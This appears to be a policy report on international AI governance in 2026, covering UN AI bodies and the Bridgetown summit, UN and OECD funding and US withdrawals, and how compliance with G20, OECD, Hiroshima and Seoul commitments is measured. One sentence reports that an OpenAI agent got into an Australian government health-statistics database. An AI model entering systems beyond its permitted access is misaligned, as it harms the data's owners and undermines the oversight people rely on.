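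The meeting also produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing AI initiatives without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested a target of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. According to Chatham House, countries could reach it by agreeing on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways of testing AI in several languages. A developer could then show that a product meets several countries' rules without paying for a separate certificate in each one. Chatham House thinks governments could do this technical work even during rivalry, but that it would not constrain the United States or China.

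Agreement on values was harder to find. EJIL: Talk!, a blog on international law, compared the written statements and found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in those from Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so a group's statement can leave out things that its members support. The blog also found few suggestions about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security. It predicts that commitments are most likely on access to technology.

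By July more than twenty governments had nominated training centres for a UN-supported network. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Most of the money for this work is still missing, and the fund would need donors to supply it.

### From New York to Bridgetown

AI was a leading subject when heads of government met at the UN in September 2026. It came up in 128 of 194 speeches, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A UN envoy later put the number at 135. By either count, attention to AI has continued to rise since the surge of interest in 2023.

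On 23 September the Security Council, chaired by France, held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter for the Council because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

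Kratsios warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That position still allows talks, and the United States had recently agreed with China on a narrow arrangement for AI incidents. But China took the opposite position on the UN's role, and both countries have a veto, so the Council is unlikely to do more than discuss frontier AI.

Guterres warned that week against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He made his most ambitious proposal two months later.

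On 23 November he and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety bodies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN preview, said the United States would send a senior diplomat and that the organisers planned no negotiated text.

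Guterres asked governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year, with independent oversight, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and support for countries that need help applying it. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, and that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation".

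allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports a less firm version of the request, in which Guterres called on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework. Beginning discussions within a year is realistic, but finishing a framework in that time would be very difficult. No UN body has a mandate to negotiate one. The closest is the consultation that the Dialogue's next co-chairs must hold, which is only meant to produce common understandings on priorities.

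The summit's Call to Action mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power.

This emphasis makes sense for safety as well as development. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Mottley said that buyers' ability to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency should be a condition of sale. Small countries cannot regulate a laboratory in California, but they can set terms for what their governments buy, especially if they do so together.

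### Why the next Secretary-General matters

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, about five weeks into the year he gave governments. The Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States, as Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) explains.

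In the Security Council's tenth informal poll on the next secretary-general, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, received 11 favourable votes, but two permanent members opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, received eight, with one permanent member opposed. The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the Council might need "contingency plans", according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Some diplomats think a senior UN official could run the organisation temporarily.

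The Secretary-General cannot make AI rules but can keep AI on the UN's agenda. Guterres commissioned the advice that led to the panel and the Dialogue, chose the panel's candidates and co-hosted a summit that no resolution required. His successor will decide how much staff time both bodies get from existing resources and whether to keep asking for the fund and the framework. A caretaker would probably have less authority to press governments on either.

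The new bodies have some protection. Chatham House points out that a Secretary-General cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could make it a lower priority. The Assembly's president, not the Secretary-General, appoints the Dialogue's co-chairs. The current panel's term runs until February 2029.

The United States opposes the UN's role in AI and can veto any candidate for Secretary-General, which gives it a strong influence over who will lead that work. However, the ballots are secret, and the permanent members are also divided over Iran, Ukraine and climate change. There is no sign so far that AI policy has decided any of the votes.

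### Whether the UN replaces the older forums

Guterres has said that the Dialogue complements the work of the OECD, the G7 and others. A post on EJIL: Talk! also concludes that it offers a place to compare their approaches and does not replace them, a view that the division of tasks supports.

| Task | Older forums | New UN bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report | Annual panel report on a wider range of subjects |
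| Political discussion | G20 and AI summits | Dialogue open to every country |
| Principles | OECD, UNESCO and G20 texts | "Common understandings" to discuss in 2027 |
| Help for individual governments | UNESCO assessments and OECD toolkit | Training network and proposed fund |
| Data on policies and AI use | OECD | No equivalent |

The overlap is greatest in science. Bengio has a leading role in both the safety report and the panel, which should limit contradictions between them but also means that they draw on some of the same people. The safety report gives more detail on the dangers of general-purpose AI, while the panel also covers development and has members appointed by the General Assembly. If money or experts' time became scarce, governments might reasonably ask whether they need both.

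Political discussion has partly moved towards the UN, as some European officials wanted after the Paris summit. But states have added a forum there without closing any existing one. The summits have continued, and the G20 has produced new texts on AI.

Each new forum takes up officials' time, and small governments may have only a few officials who understand AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the G7, the UN Dialogue and ITU's AI for Good summit all met within about six weeks in 2026. The Assembly reduced the burden by scheduling the Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, but it cannot control when other forums meet.

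Unlike the other forums, the UN can offer a discussion in which every state has equal standing. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes this as both the Dialogue's main advantage and its greatest difficulty, because broad participation makes it harder to agree on specifics. The first Dialogue avoided that difficulty by leaving the summary to its co-chairs. At the second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, governments are expected to work towards common understandings.

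Britain's G20 summit in Manchester will take place a few days after the deadline Guterres set in Bridgetown. If Britain secures its compact on AI safety at the summit, governments may treat it as the framework Guterres asked for, even though most UN members will have had no vote on it.

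## Budgets, unpaid dues and withdrawals

The UN's scientific panel on AI and its annual Dialogue have to run on the organisation's existing resources, which nearly ran out in 2026. On 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva, the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the regular budget had no cash beyond August. The Dialogue still went ahead, and the panel finished its report on time. AI work can continue through a financial crisis at the organisation that runs it, but much depends on who funds the work.

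### How money reaches AI work

Assessed contributions go into a core budget and give UN bodies a regular income for staff and core programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025). Voluntary contributions often pay for one project for a few years. Governments can also second officials, lending them to an organisation while continuing to pay their salaries, and this help may not appear in the organisation's budget. A country that hosts a summit usually pays for most of the preparation.

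Whether a core budget cut reduces AI work depends on where managers or member states make the savings. They may protect AI because governments now care about it, or they may cut whatever is easiest. *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that the World Trade Organization planned to cut about 10% of its spending after the United States fell back into arrears and more members paid late. The plan included hiring freezes and fewer short-term staff. A young AI team is likely to have more temporary staff and vacancies than an older department, so these measures could hurt it even if nobody intended to reduce AI work.

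A project ends when its donor stops paying, unless someone else funds it. Suppose an organisation spends EUR 100 million a year, including EUR 2 million on an AI team, and a member that supplies 8% of the total leaves. If the member paid all EUR 8 million as dues and the AI team relied on the core budget, an even cut would take EUR 160,000 from the team, roughly the cost of one or two specialists. If the member instead paid EUR 6 million in dues and donated EUR 2 million to the AI team, the team would lose its whole budget and the other programmes about 6% of theirs.

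Managers could save the team by moving core money to it, which would leave less for every other programme. If the departing government had also lent the team two officials, they would probably go home too, and that loss would not appear in any budget table.

Recent American spending suggests that donations are easier to cut than dues. Devex's *Trump pulls funding from dozens of international groups* reported that the United States promised the UN $2 billion for humanitarian crises, after giving $8 billion to $10 billion a year in voluntary funding. Congress's main budget for dues fell by only 8% between the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years. Humanitarian aid differs greatly from AI policy, but donations are optional in both.

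### What Washington requested and what Congress approved

The US president proposes a budget and Congress decides how much to provide. Three accounts cover most of the relevant money: dues to more than 40 international organisations, dues for UN peacekeeping, and voluntary contributions to UN funds and similar bodies. The figures below come from *United Nations Issues* and the Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026). Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

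| Millions of US dollars | Dues to organisations | Peacekeeping dues | Voluntary contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, law | 1,510 | 1,164 | 437 |
| 2025, law after cancellations | 1,375 | 1,076 | 0 |
| 2026, president's request | 264 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026, law | 1,389 | 1,231 | 339 |
| 2027, president's request | 292 | 0 | 0 |
| 2027, House bill | 310 | 490 | 0 |

The policy changed with the new administration. For 2025, the Biden administration had requested $1.23 billion for peacekeeping alone, according to an earlier edition of *United Nations Issues*.

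President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the budget for dues by about four fifths and to end the other two accounts. Congress rejected most of this for 2026, and the law signed that February left dues fairly close to their 2024 level. The 2027 figures are still proposals. The House of Representatives passed its 2027 bill in July, but a temporary law keeps spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December 2026.

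The House bill is a poor guide to the final amount. Devex's *How the UN's financial future keeps getting worse* reported that a House committee had also proposed about $310 million for dues in 2026. The final law provided more than four times as much.

In July 2025, Congress cancelled about $1 billion it had already approved: about $202 million for dues, $361 million for peacekeeping and $437 million for voluntary contributions. This eliminated the entire voluntary budget for that year, which again suggests that voluntary contributions are easier to cut than dues.

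Even money that Congress approves may arrive late or not at all. Congress usually provides a lump sum for dues, which the administration divides among organisations. The administration has delayed or halted some UN payments. For 2026, Congress held back 10% of the money for certain UN bodies until the secretary of state reports progress on matters such as public audits and whistleblower protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026).

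The administration also planned to pay fewer organisations. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* counts 74 organisations with core American funding in the 2024 budget documents. The administration expected to fund 31 in 2025 and asked for money for 25 in 2026, although it left open the possibility of funding more. Kenny and Collinson (2026), in *From Great Lakes Parasites to Martian Microbes*, found that actual payments in 2025 held steady for some little-known technical bodies but fell for many others.

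ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helps run the UN Dialogue on AI, did better than most. It was one of five bodies the administration specifically intended to keep funding in 2026, according to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?* The other four deal with nuclear energy, aviation, shipping and chemical weapons. For 2027, the administration wants to limit its support to seven bodies, according to USGLC's *FY27 International Affairs Budget Analysis* (2026).

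ITU's place on the list of five organisations that Washington wants to keep does not guarantee that it will receive its money. The chemical weapons watchdog is also on the list, but in November 2026 its head told members that a quarter of its annual budget of EUR 83 million was missing, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The agency may have to pause its work destroying banned munitions in Syria.

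### The order to leave 66 organisations

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 organisations, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all. For UN bodies, withdrawal means that American officials stop taking part in them or funding them "to the extent permitted by law". The order does not mention AI. The White House accused many of the 66 of promoting "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs".

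The OECD, GPAI, ITU and the G20 are not on the list. UNESCO is also missing, but Washington had already announced in July 2025 that it would leave. The UN's AI panel and Dialogue are not listed either, though the United States voted against the panel's members a month later. The AI summits could not be listed because they have no membership to leave.

A few of the 66 did work on digital policy or AI:

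- The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments, promotes human rights on the internet and had recently worked on guidelines for governing AI.
- The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on law and democracy, has called for stricter rules on spyware.
- The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cybersecurity.
- The United Nations University publishes research on AI governance, among many other subjects.

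The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model for the AI panel that Canada and France proposed in 2018. An administration that leaves the climate panel is unlikely to support a strong scientific body for AI.

The departures involve little money. The Center for Global Development calculates that the 22 funded organisations the United States has now left received 4% of what it spent on international organisations in 2023. Without the World Health Organization and UNESCO, the share falls below 1%. Bodies that the United States did not leave have lost far more. American commitments to its ten largest recipients, excluding NATO, fell from about $11.1 billion in 2023 to $4.3 billion in 2025.

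The political damage may be larger. Linzer and Bhatia (2026), in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*, argue that the Freedom Online Coalition, which the United States chaired as recently as 2023, gave democracies a place to coordinate before difficult negotiations, such as those over the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention. Linzer and Bhatia work for the Center for Democracy & Technology, which campaigned for stronger human rights protections in that convention, and they have a stake in such groups. But their point about coordination is sensible, because governments that rarely meet will find it harder to agree on a position. They also note that the order might be only symbolic until Washington takes the formal steps to leave each body.

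The list could still grow, since the president wrote that his review of further findings was continuing.

### The UN's cash crisis

UN members adopted a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, about 7% less than the year before. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a 15% cut, which some accounts, including one from the Congressional Research Service, give as the final reduction. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus article, distinguishes the proposed cut from the adopted one and reports that the UN abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January. Guterres has proposed cutting a further $40.8 million, or 1.2%, for 2027, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026). Members have not yet adopted that proposal.

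The lower budget cannot solve the UN's more urgent problem, which is that some members do not pay their share. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* reported that in January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse".

The United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget each year, compared with China's 20%. At the end of April 2026 it accounted for 73% of all unpaid regular dues. The UN spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said it paid $725 million in mid-September, along with $102 million for peacekeeping. At the end of that month it still owed $1.31 billion for the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt is much older than this administration. Congress has capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25% since 1994, and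 the UN now charges slightly more than that.

Until this year, a UN rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members, including those in arrears. If members owed $100 and paid only $80, the UN could spend only $80 but still had to credit them with the $20 it had never received.

On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule, for a trial period of four years, so that the UN returns only money it has. Ramanathan said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) that the UN would otherwise have had to give up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027. He compared the UN to a boat, saying the change keeps it from sinking but does not make it strong enough to keep sailing.

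The AI panel and Dialogue share staff and money with the rest of the UN, so budget cuts could weaken them gradually. A department that has lost posts may have less time for the panel's extra briefs or for helping small countries attend the Dialogue. Outsiders would find it hard to see such a cut because neither body has a separate budget.

The United States could also lose its vote in the General Assembly, which can happen when a member's arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two years. In August 2026, casquebleu estimated in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?* that Washington might have to pay around $1 billion to keep its vote in 2027. The September payments came to $827 million, so the risk has fallen but may not have disappeared. The timing matters because the Assembly can reconsider both AI bodies in the session that begins in September 2027. One American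 vote would probably not change the result, but a government without a vote has less influence over other governments that want its support on other matters.

The United States is also using its debt to bargain. In April 2026 it reportedly told other members that it would pay a significant part of what it owed if Guterres made changes such as reforming staff pensions and cutting more senior posts. The reported conditions concern the UN's administration and do not seem to include AI.

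### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO is better prepared to lose American money than many other UN bodies. It has a budget of about $1.4 billion, and the American share had fallen to about 8% by the time the United States announced its departure (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025). UNESCO found other donors after the first Trump administration withdrew from it in 2018. By comparison, the UN's refugee agency received more than half of its government funding from the United States in 2024, Schaefer (2026) told a committee of the House of Representatives.

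Cottiero and Haggard divide UNESCO's budget into education, the environment, social cohesion and technology. They do not give a figure for AI or show which donors pay for it, so the loss to UNESCO's AI ethics programme could be much larger or smaller than 8%.

It also matters who the new donors are. China was already the largest contributor to UNESCO's regular budget by 2020 and was also increasing its voluntary contributions, including for education projects in Africa. Cottiero and Haggard argue that China can use its position to lead on standards for AI in education. Their concern is reasonable but still a prediction, because they show that Chinese money has influenced some UNESCO projects but give no example of an AI standard that changed because of it.

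The OECD depends more heavily on the United States. Its budgets totalled EUR 352 million in 2024. About EUR 230 million was the main budget, to which all members contribute, and the rest paid for programmes that only some countries support. The United States contributed 18.3% of the main budget in 2023, which would be about EUR 42 million at the 2024 level. GPAI also relies on the main budget, and the fees from its members outside the OECD are far too small to replace the American contribution. The OECD's budget summary does not show what it spends on AI.

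In July 2025 House Republicans proposed ending American funding for the OECD. They objected to its work on minimum corporate taxes and digital taxes, according to Financial News' *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025). The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, responded by calling the United States "an important founding member". The president's withdrawal order six months later did not include the OECD, and there appear to be no public reports that the United States is behind on its dues to the organisation.

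But the International Energy Agency, a separate organisation with close ties to the OECD, shows how quickly this could change. In February 2026 the United States was two years behind on its dues there, two officials said (Mathiesen and Munster, 2026, *US two years behind on payments to energy club*). Washington was also threatening to leave unless the agency stopped modelling a path to net-zero emissions. Neither organisation's dispute was about AI, but the OECD's AI staff could lose funding over a tax dispute even if every member were happy with their work.

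### National institutes and summit hosts

Governments pay for their AI safety institutes from their own budgets, so unpaid UN dues do not affect them. But a government can shrink its institute without consulting any other. A British spending cut, for example, could also damage the International AI Safety Report, whose secretariat is part of the British institute. The institutes' budgets are hard to compare because some may receive computing power or research grants separately.

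Summits depend on what the host is willing to spend. Switzerland expects to pay nearly 6 million Swiss francs to organise the Geneva summit in June 2027, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It will accept sponsorship but says sponsors must have no influence on the agenda or the political results. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) calls the budget rather small and reports that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, still expects the summit to succeed.

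Rösti said the summit's main goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. Hosts can justify the expense at home because they expect publicity and investment in return, which helps explain why the summits have continued while governments argue over UN dues. But the money covers only one event, and the Swiss estimate for two days in Geneva is about what Andrew Wyckoff, the former OECD official, thought a new international body would need for a year.

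## Whether commitments are carried out

A government can pay its dues and host a summit without doing anything it promised there. Checking compliance requires deciding what counts as keeping a promise. Of the five forums, the G20 has the longest series of compliance scores. Newer data cover OECD countries' AI policies, company conduct and UNESCO's work with individual governments.

### How the G20 scores work

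The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto has followed up on G20 summits since 2008. After each summit its analysts list the commitments in the leaders' declaration, choose some to assess, and search public documents and news reports for what each member did. A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment (Wu and Kaur, 2025, *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*). The analysts then average the scores and convert the average, S, into a percentage, 50 × (S + 1).

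The percentage is not the share of governments that carried out their commitments. Suppose 12 of 20 members comply fully, six comply partly and two fail. The scores add up to 12 − 2 = 10, so the average is 10 ÷ 20 = +0.5 and the percentage is 50 × 1.5 = 75%. But 15 full scores and five failures also give 75%, as do ten full scores and ten partial ones. If every member complied only partly, the result would be 50%.

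The analysts assessed only nine of the 290 commitments from the 2023 New Delhi summit and 13 of the 174 from the 2024 Rio de Janeiro summit. They choose commitments that reflect the summit's main subjects and the host's priorities, and that members can at least partly carry out within a year. The one-year condition is reasonable for an annual report, but it favours easier promises and probably raises the scores.

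### Two scores for AI

The G20 adopted its AI Principles in 2019. The analysts scored a commitment on AI only twice in their final reports on the six summits from 2019 to 2024. The Rome average comes from Daily Maverick (2022), a South African news site, and the other figures come from the final reports.

| Summit | Commitments assessed | AI score | Average for all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka, 2019 | 19 | None | 79% |
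| Riyadh, 2020 | 20 | None | 85% |
| Rome, 2021 | 21 | 73% | 73% |
| Bali, 2022 | 15 | None | 79% |
| New Delhi, 2023 | 9 | 100% | 85% |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 13 | None | 70% |

The rise from 73% to 100% is not clear evidence of progress, because the two promises were very different. In Rome, leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small firms. *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) set a demanding test. For full marks, a member had to take strong action in five areas: research, data and digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Strong action meant spending money, changing laws or building institutions. Declarations of intent and attendance at talks did not count, and some of the measures had to be aimed at small firms. Ten members passed, nine complied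 partly and South Africa failed.

The five areas come from the recommendations to governments, which the G20 only took note of in 2019, so the analysts held members to a more practical standard than their ministers had been willing to endorse.

At the 2023 New Delhi summit, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Under the guidelines in Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report*, verbal affirmation could count as action on this promise, as could work in the OECD or another forum. All 20 members received full marks, and the AI commitment ranked first among the nine assessed.

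The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) put the AI score at 95% and gave only Argentina and Mexico partial marks. The final report credited Argentina partly for a UN resolution on AI in March 2024. The General Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus, so a government could support it simply by not objecting.

The scorers also changed. Until the Bali summit, the Toronto group worked with a Russian state academy in Moscow, and one of the academy's researchers led the 2021 assessment of AI. He gave Russia only partial marks, so there is no obvious favouritism. The Toronto group assessed the 2023 commitment on its own. Because the second assessment covered a new commitment and used a looser test and a new team, the two AI scores cannot show whether governments improved.

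*G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) reports average compliance by subject for 2008 to 2024. Digital policy, which includes AI, averages 75%, compared with 71% for all subjects, 81% for macroeconomic policy, 70% for climate change and 65% for gender equality. The perfect AI score from 2023 does not seem to have raised the digital average, because the table gives 2021 as the year of the latest digital assessments. Scores for digital commitments were also above the overall average in years without an AI score, at 85% for compatible data rules in 2019, 83% for cross-border data flows in 2022 and 79% for the transparency of online platforms in 2024.

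### Action after a summit, or because of it

The analysts count what a government does after a summit, whether or not the summit was the reason. Argentina's first credited action after New Delhi was a seminar on web accessibility and AI on 20 September 2023, ten days after the summit ended. Its first credited actions after Rome were research and innovation grants dated 1 November 2021, the day after leaders published their declaration. Officials must have planned both the seminar and the grants well before the summits. Several of the grants were for technology in general, so even under the stricter 2021 test, the analysts credited spending that was only loosely connected to AI.

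At the Osaka summit in June 2019, G20 leaders promised to improve their readiness for public health emergencies. *2019 G20 Osaka Summit Final Compliance Report* (Lopez and Popova, 2020) gave every member full marks on this commitment. The assessment period ran until October 2020 and included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. The case is extreme because governments would have taken emergency measures that year whatever they had signed in Osaka.

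AI had a milder version of the same effect after 2023. Heads of government were discussing it widely and new forums were opening, so a G20 member would have had difficulty going thirteen months without joining an international discussion of AI governance.

A fairer test of whether commitments influence governments would compare G20 members with similar countries outside the group, or compare policies before and after a commitment. The compliance scores are based on neither comparison. They can still show that a commitment was broken, since a government that did nothing was not influenced by it.

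### Why vague promises score well

A government can keep a promise to "further discussions" in many ways, from hosting a conference to sending an official to Paris, but it can keep a promise to pass a particular law by a particular date only by passing that law in time. The more ways there are to keep a promise, the more likely it is that a government's ordinary business will include one of them.

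The *2022 G20 Bali Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra, Khan and Ignatov, 2023) notes that analysts judge members against the exact commitment, not against what would solve the underlying problem. When a commitment is new, analysts may also treat an intention to act as a sign of compliance. Both rules are fair to governments, which should answer for what they promised, but they also let leaders raise their future scores by promising less.

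On trade, by contrast, leaders promised in Osaka to strive to "keep our markets open", which is easy to break because a single new tariff counts against it. Members scored 44%, the lowest result of that year. The *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Noh and Ignatov 2021) put the same promise last again a year later, with 56%. In *G7 France*, Sonja Dobson, of the sister group that scores the G7, also points to cost, attributing the G7's high compliance on development to low-cost actions within the leaders' direct control.

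A weaker text can therefore still get a high score. According to the G20 Research Group, the 2025 Johannesburg declaration contains 195 commitments, more than average, but most are "weak rather than strong" and largely promise to continue existing work. The AI Prosperity Objectives from Chapel Hill, which members "will seek to" pursue, would be even easier to meet. Almost every G20 government already runs some kind of digital training programme.

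Kirton also finds that G20 governments tend to comply more on subjects where they have made more commitments, and macroeconomic policy ranks first on both measures. This complicates the American case for a shorter G20 agenda, because making fewer promises may not lead governments to keep more of them. However, the pattern could arise because leaders make more promises on subjects where they already intend to act.

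### The OECD's index of national policies

The OECD uses statistics instead of a list of each government's actions. *The OECD.AI Index* (OECD, 2026), published in February, measures countries' AI capabilities and their progress on the OECD Recommendation. It combines 28 indicators for member countries by putting them on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Where a country has no data, the index uses an estimate.

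The OECD explains that the index covers the Recommendation's five policy areas for governments, the same areas the G20 analysts used for the Rome commitment. It does not score the five principles, which cover matters such as human rights, transparency and accountability. A country could therefore score well by investing heavily in research and computing power while protecting people poorly. The index also leaves out the nine non-OECD adherents to the principles, although the Recommendation applies to them too.

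Capability and compliance are hard to separate here. A rich country with strong universities would score well on research whether or not it had endorsed anything. The growth of national AI strategies is also hard to attribute to the Recommendation. Only a few countries had a strategy in 2017. The OECD later counted more than 50, and it presents the increase as a sign that governments are carrying out the Recommendation. But France published its strategy in March 2018, more than a year before the Recommendation existed, and governments had economic reasons to copy one another.

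The OECD probably influenced the content of national policies more than the decision to have them. Ministries starting from nothing could use its principles as a checklist and see what other countries had done. The index cannot measure that influence, because doing so would require comparing drafts of national strategies with the OECD text. The first edition does provide a baseline for later ones, and the OECD intends to use the index for monitoring.

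### Company reports under the Hiroshima code

In its Hiroshima code of conduct, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and sharing information. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024). The OECD tried out a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, then opened the reporting system to everyone in February 2025. Organisations answer questions about their own practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

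The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. On 4 May 2026, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and campaign group in Washington, counted 25 reporting organisations in its *Hiroshima AI Process*. Participation had apparently not grown in a year, even though AI companies had multiplied and the OECD accepts reports at any time.

The OECD responded by making the form easier to complete, which it said would help small and medium-sized firms in particular (OECD, 2026). It demonstrated the new version at its ministerial meeting in June. Reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will go into the OECD's next review. A simpler form could bring in more companies, but a higher number of reports next year might then reflect that each one takes less work.

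The existing reports are also hard to compare. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research site, summarises the problems of the first round. Some organisations described one model while others described the whole company, and some marked questions "not applicable". About half of the people working in AI had heard of the framework but did not understand it well. Participants did report benefits, including clearer internal responsibilities.

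The reports would not exist without the G7 and the OECD. It is less clear whether companies changed their behaviour, because several large developers were already publishing their own safety policies and could reuse the material. According to the CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the ten companies that had pledged to join the first round were all American or Japanese. Japan started the Hiroshima process, and four of the ten were Japanese, which suggests that a sponsoring government can at least persuade its own companies to take part.

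The OECD does not certify the companies it lists. It invites them to update their reports every year but cannot require them to. A company with poor practices can avoid embarrassment by not reporting, so the 25 organisations that reported are unlikely to be typical.

### Safety policies promised in Seoul

The promises that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were far more specific than anything governments have agreed on in the G20. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the main ones were that each company would publish a safety framework with its methods for measuring the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to release details of their thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025.

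Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in Seoul, and four joined later. The list of signatories last gained names on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counts twelve companies with published frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

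Of the remaining eight, two published something different. IBM summarised its existing practices without dealing with severe risks, and Samsung issued a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Some may have published something since METR made its list.

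If the Toronto analysts scored the companies' record as 12 cases of full compliance, two of partial compliance and six failures, the result would be 65%. G20 governments received 100% for cooperating and talking about AI governance. The companies' lower score is little evidence against them, because they had promised a document that outsiders could look for and read.

Not all twelve frameworks resulted from the Seoul summit. METR dates the first voluntary policies to September 2023, eight months before Seoul, and the companies that adopted them early would probably have continued without it. The summit's influence is easier to see among the companies that followed. Several frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline, and companies with no earlier policy had a public promise to meet. The governments' own Seoul promise on thresholds had lapsed by then. Journalists and researchers tracked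 which companies had published, but nobody did the same for governments.

Publishing a policy is still a limited test of whether a company keeps its commitments. METR says that its index does not endorse the content of the policies, and some of them allow a company to relax its safeguards if competitors take greater risks. It is much easier for outsiders to check that a threshold exists than to check whether a company would stop work on a profitable model that crossed it.

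### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO's readiness assessments of national laws, skills and infrastructure can be attributed most clearly to a forum, because few governments would have carried out these assessments on their own.

There is little public evidence of how many countries have finished the assessment. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* says in its summary of 2024 that "many countries" carried it out, but gives no number. Tech Policy Press' *Key findings from the artificial intelligence and democracy values index* reports the most notable progress in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Asia. The article presents CAIDP's own findings, so it is not independent confirmation, but it does suggest that UNESCO is reaching governments that the OECD index and the Hiroshima reports mostly do not cover.

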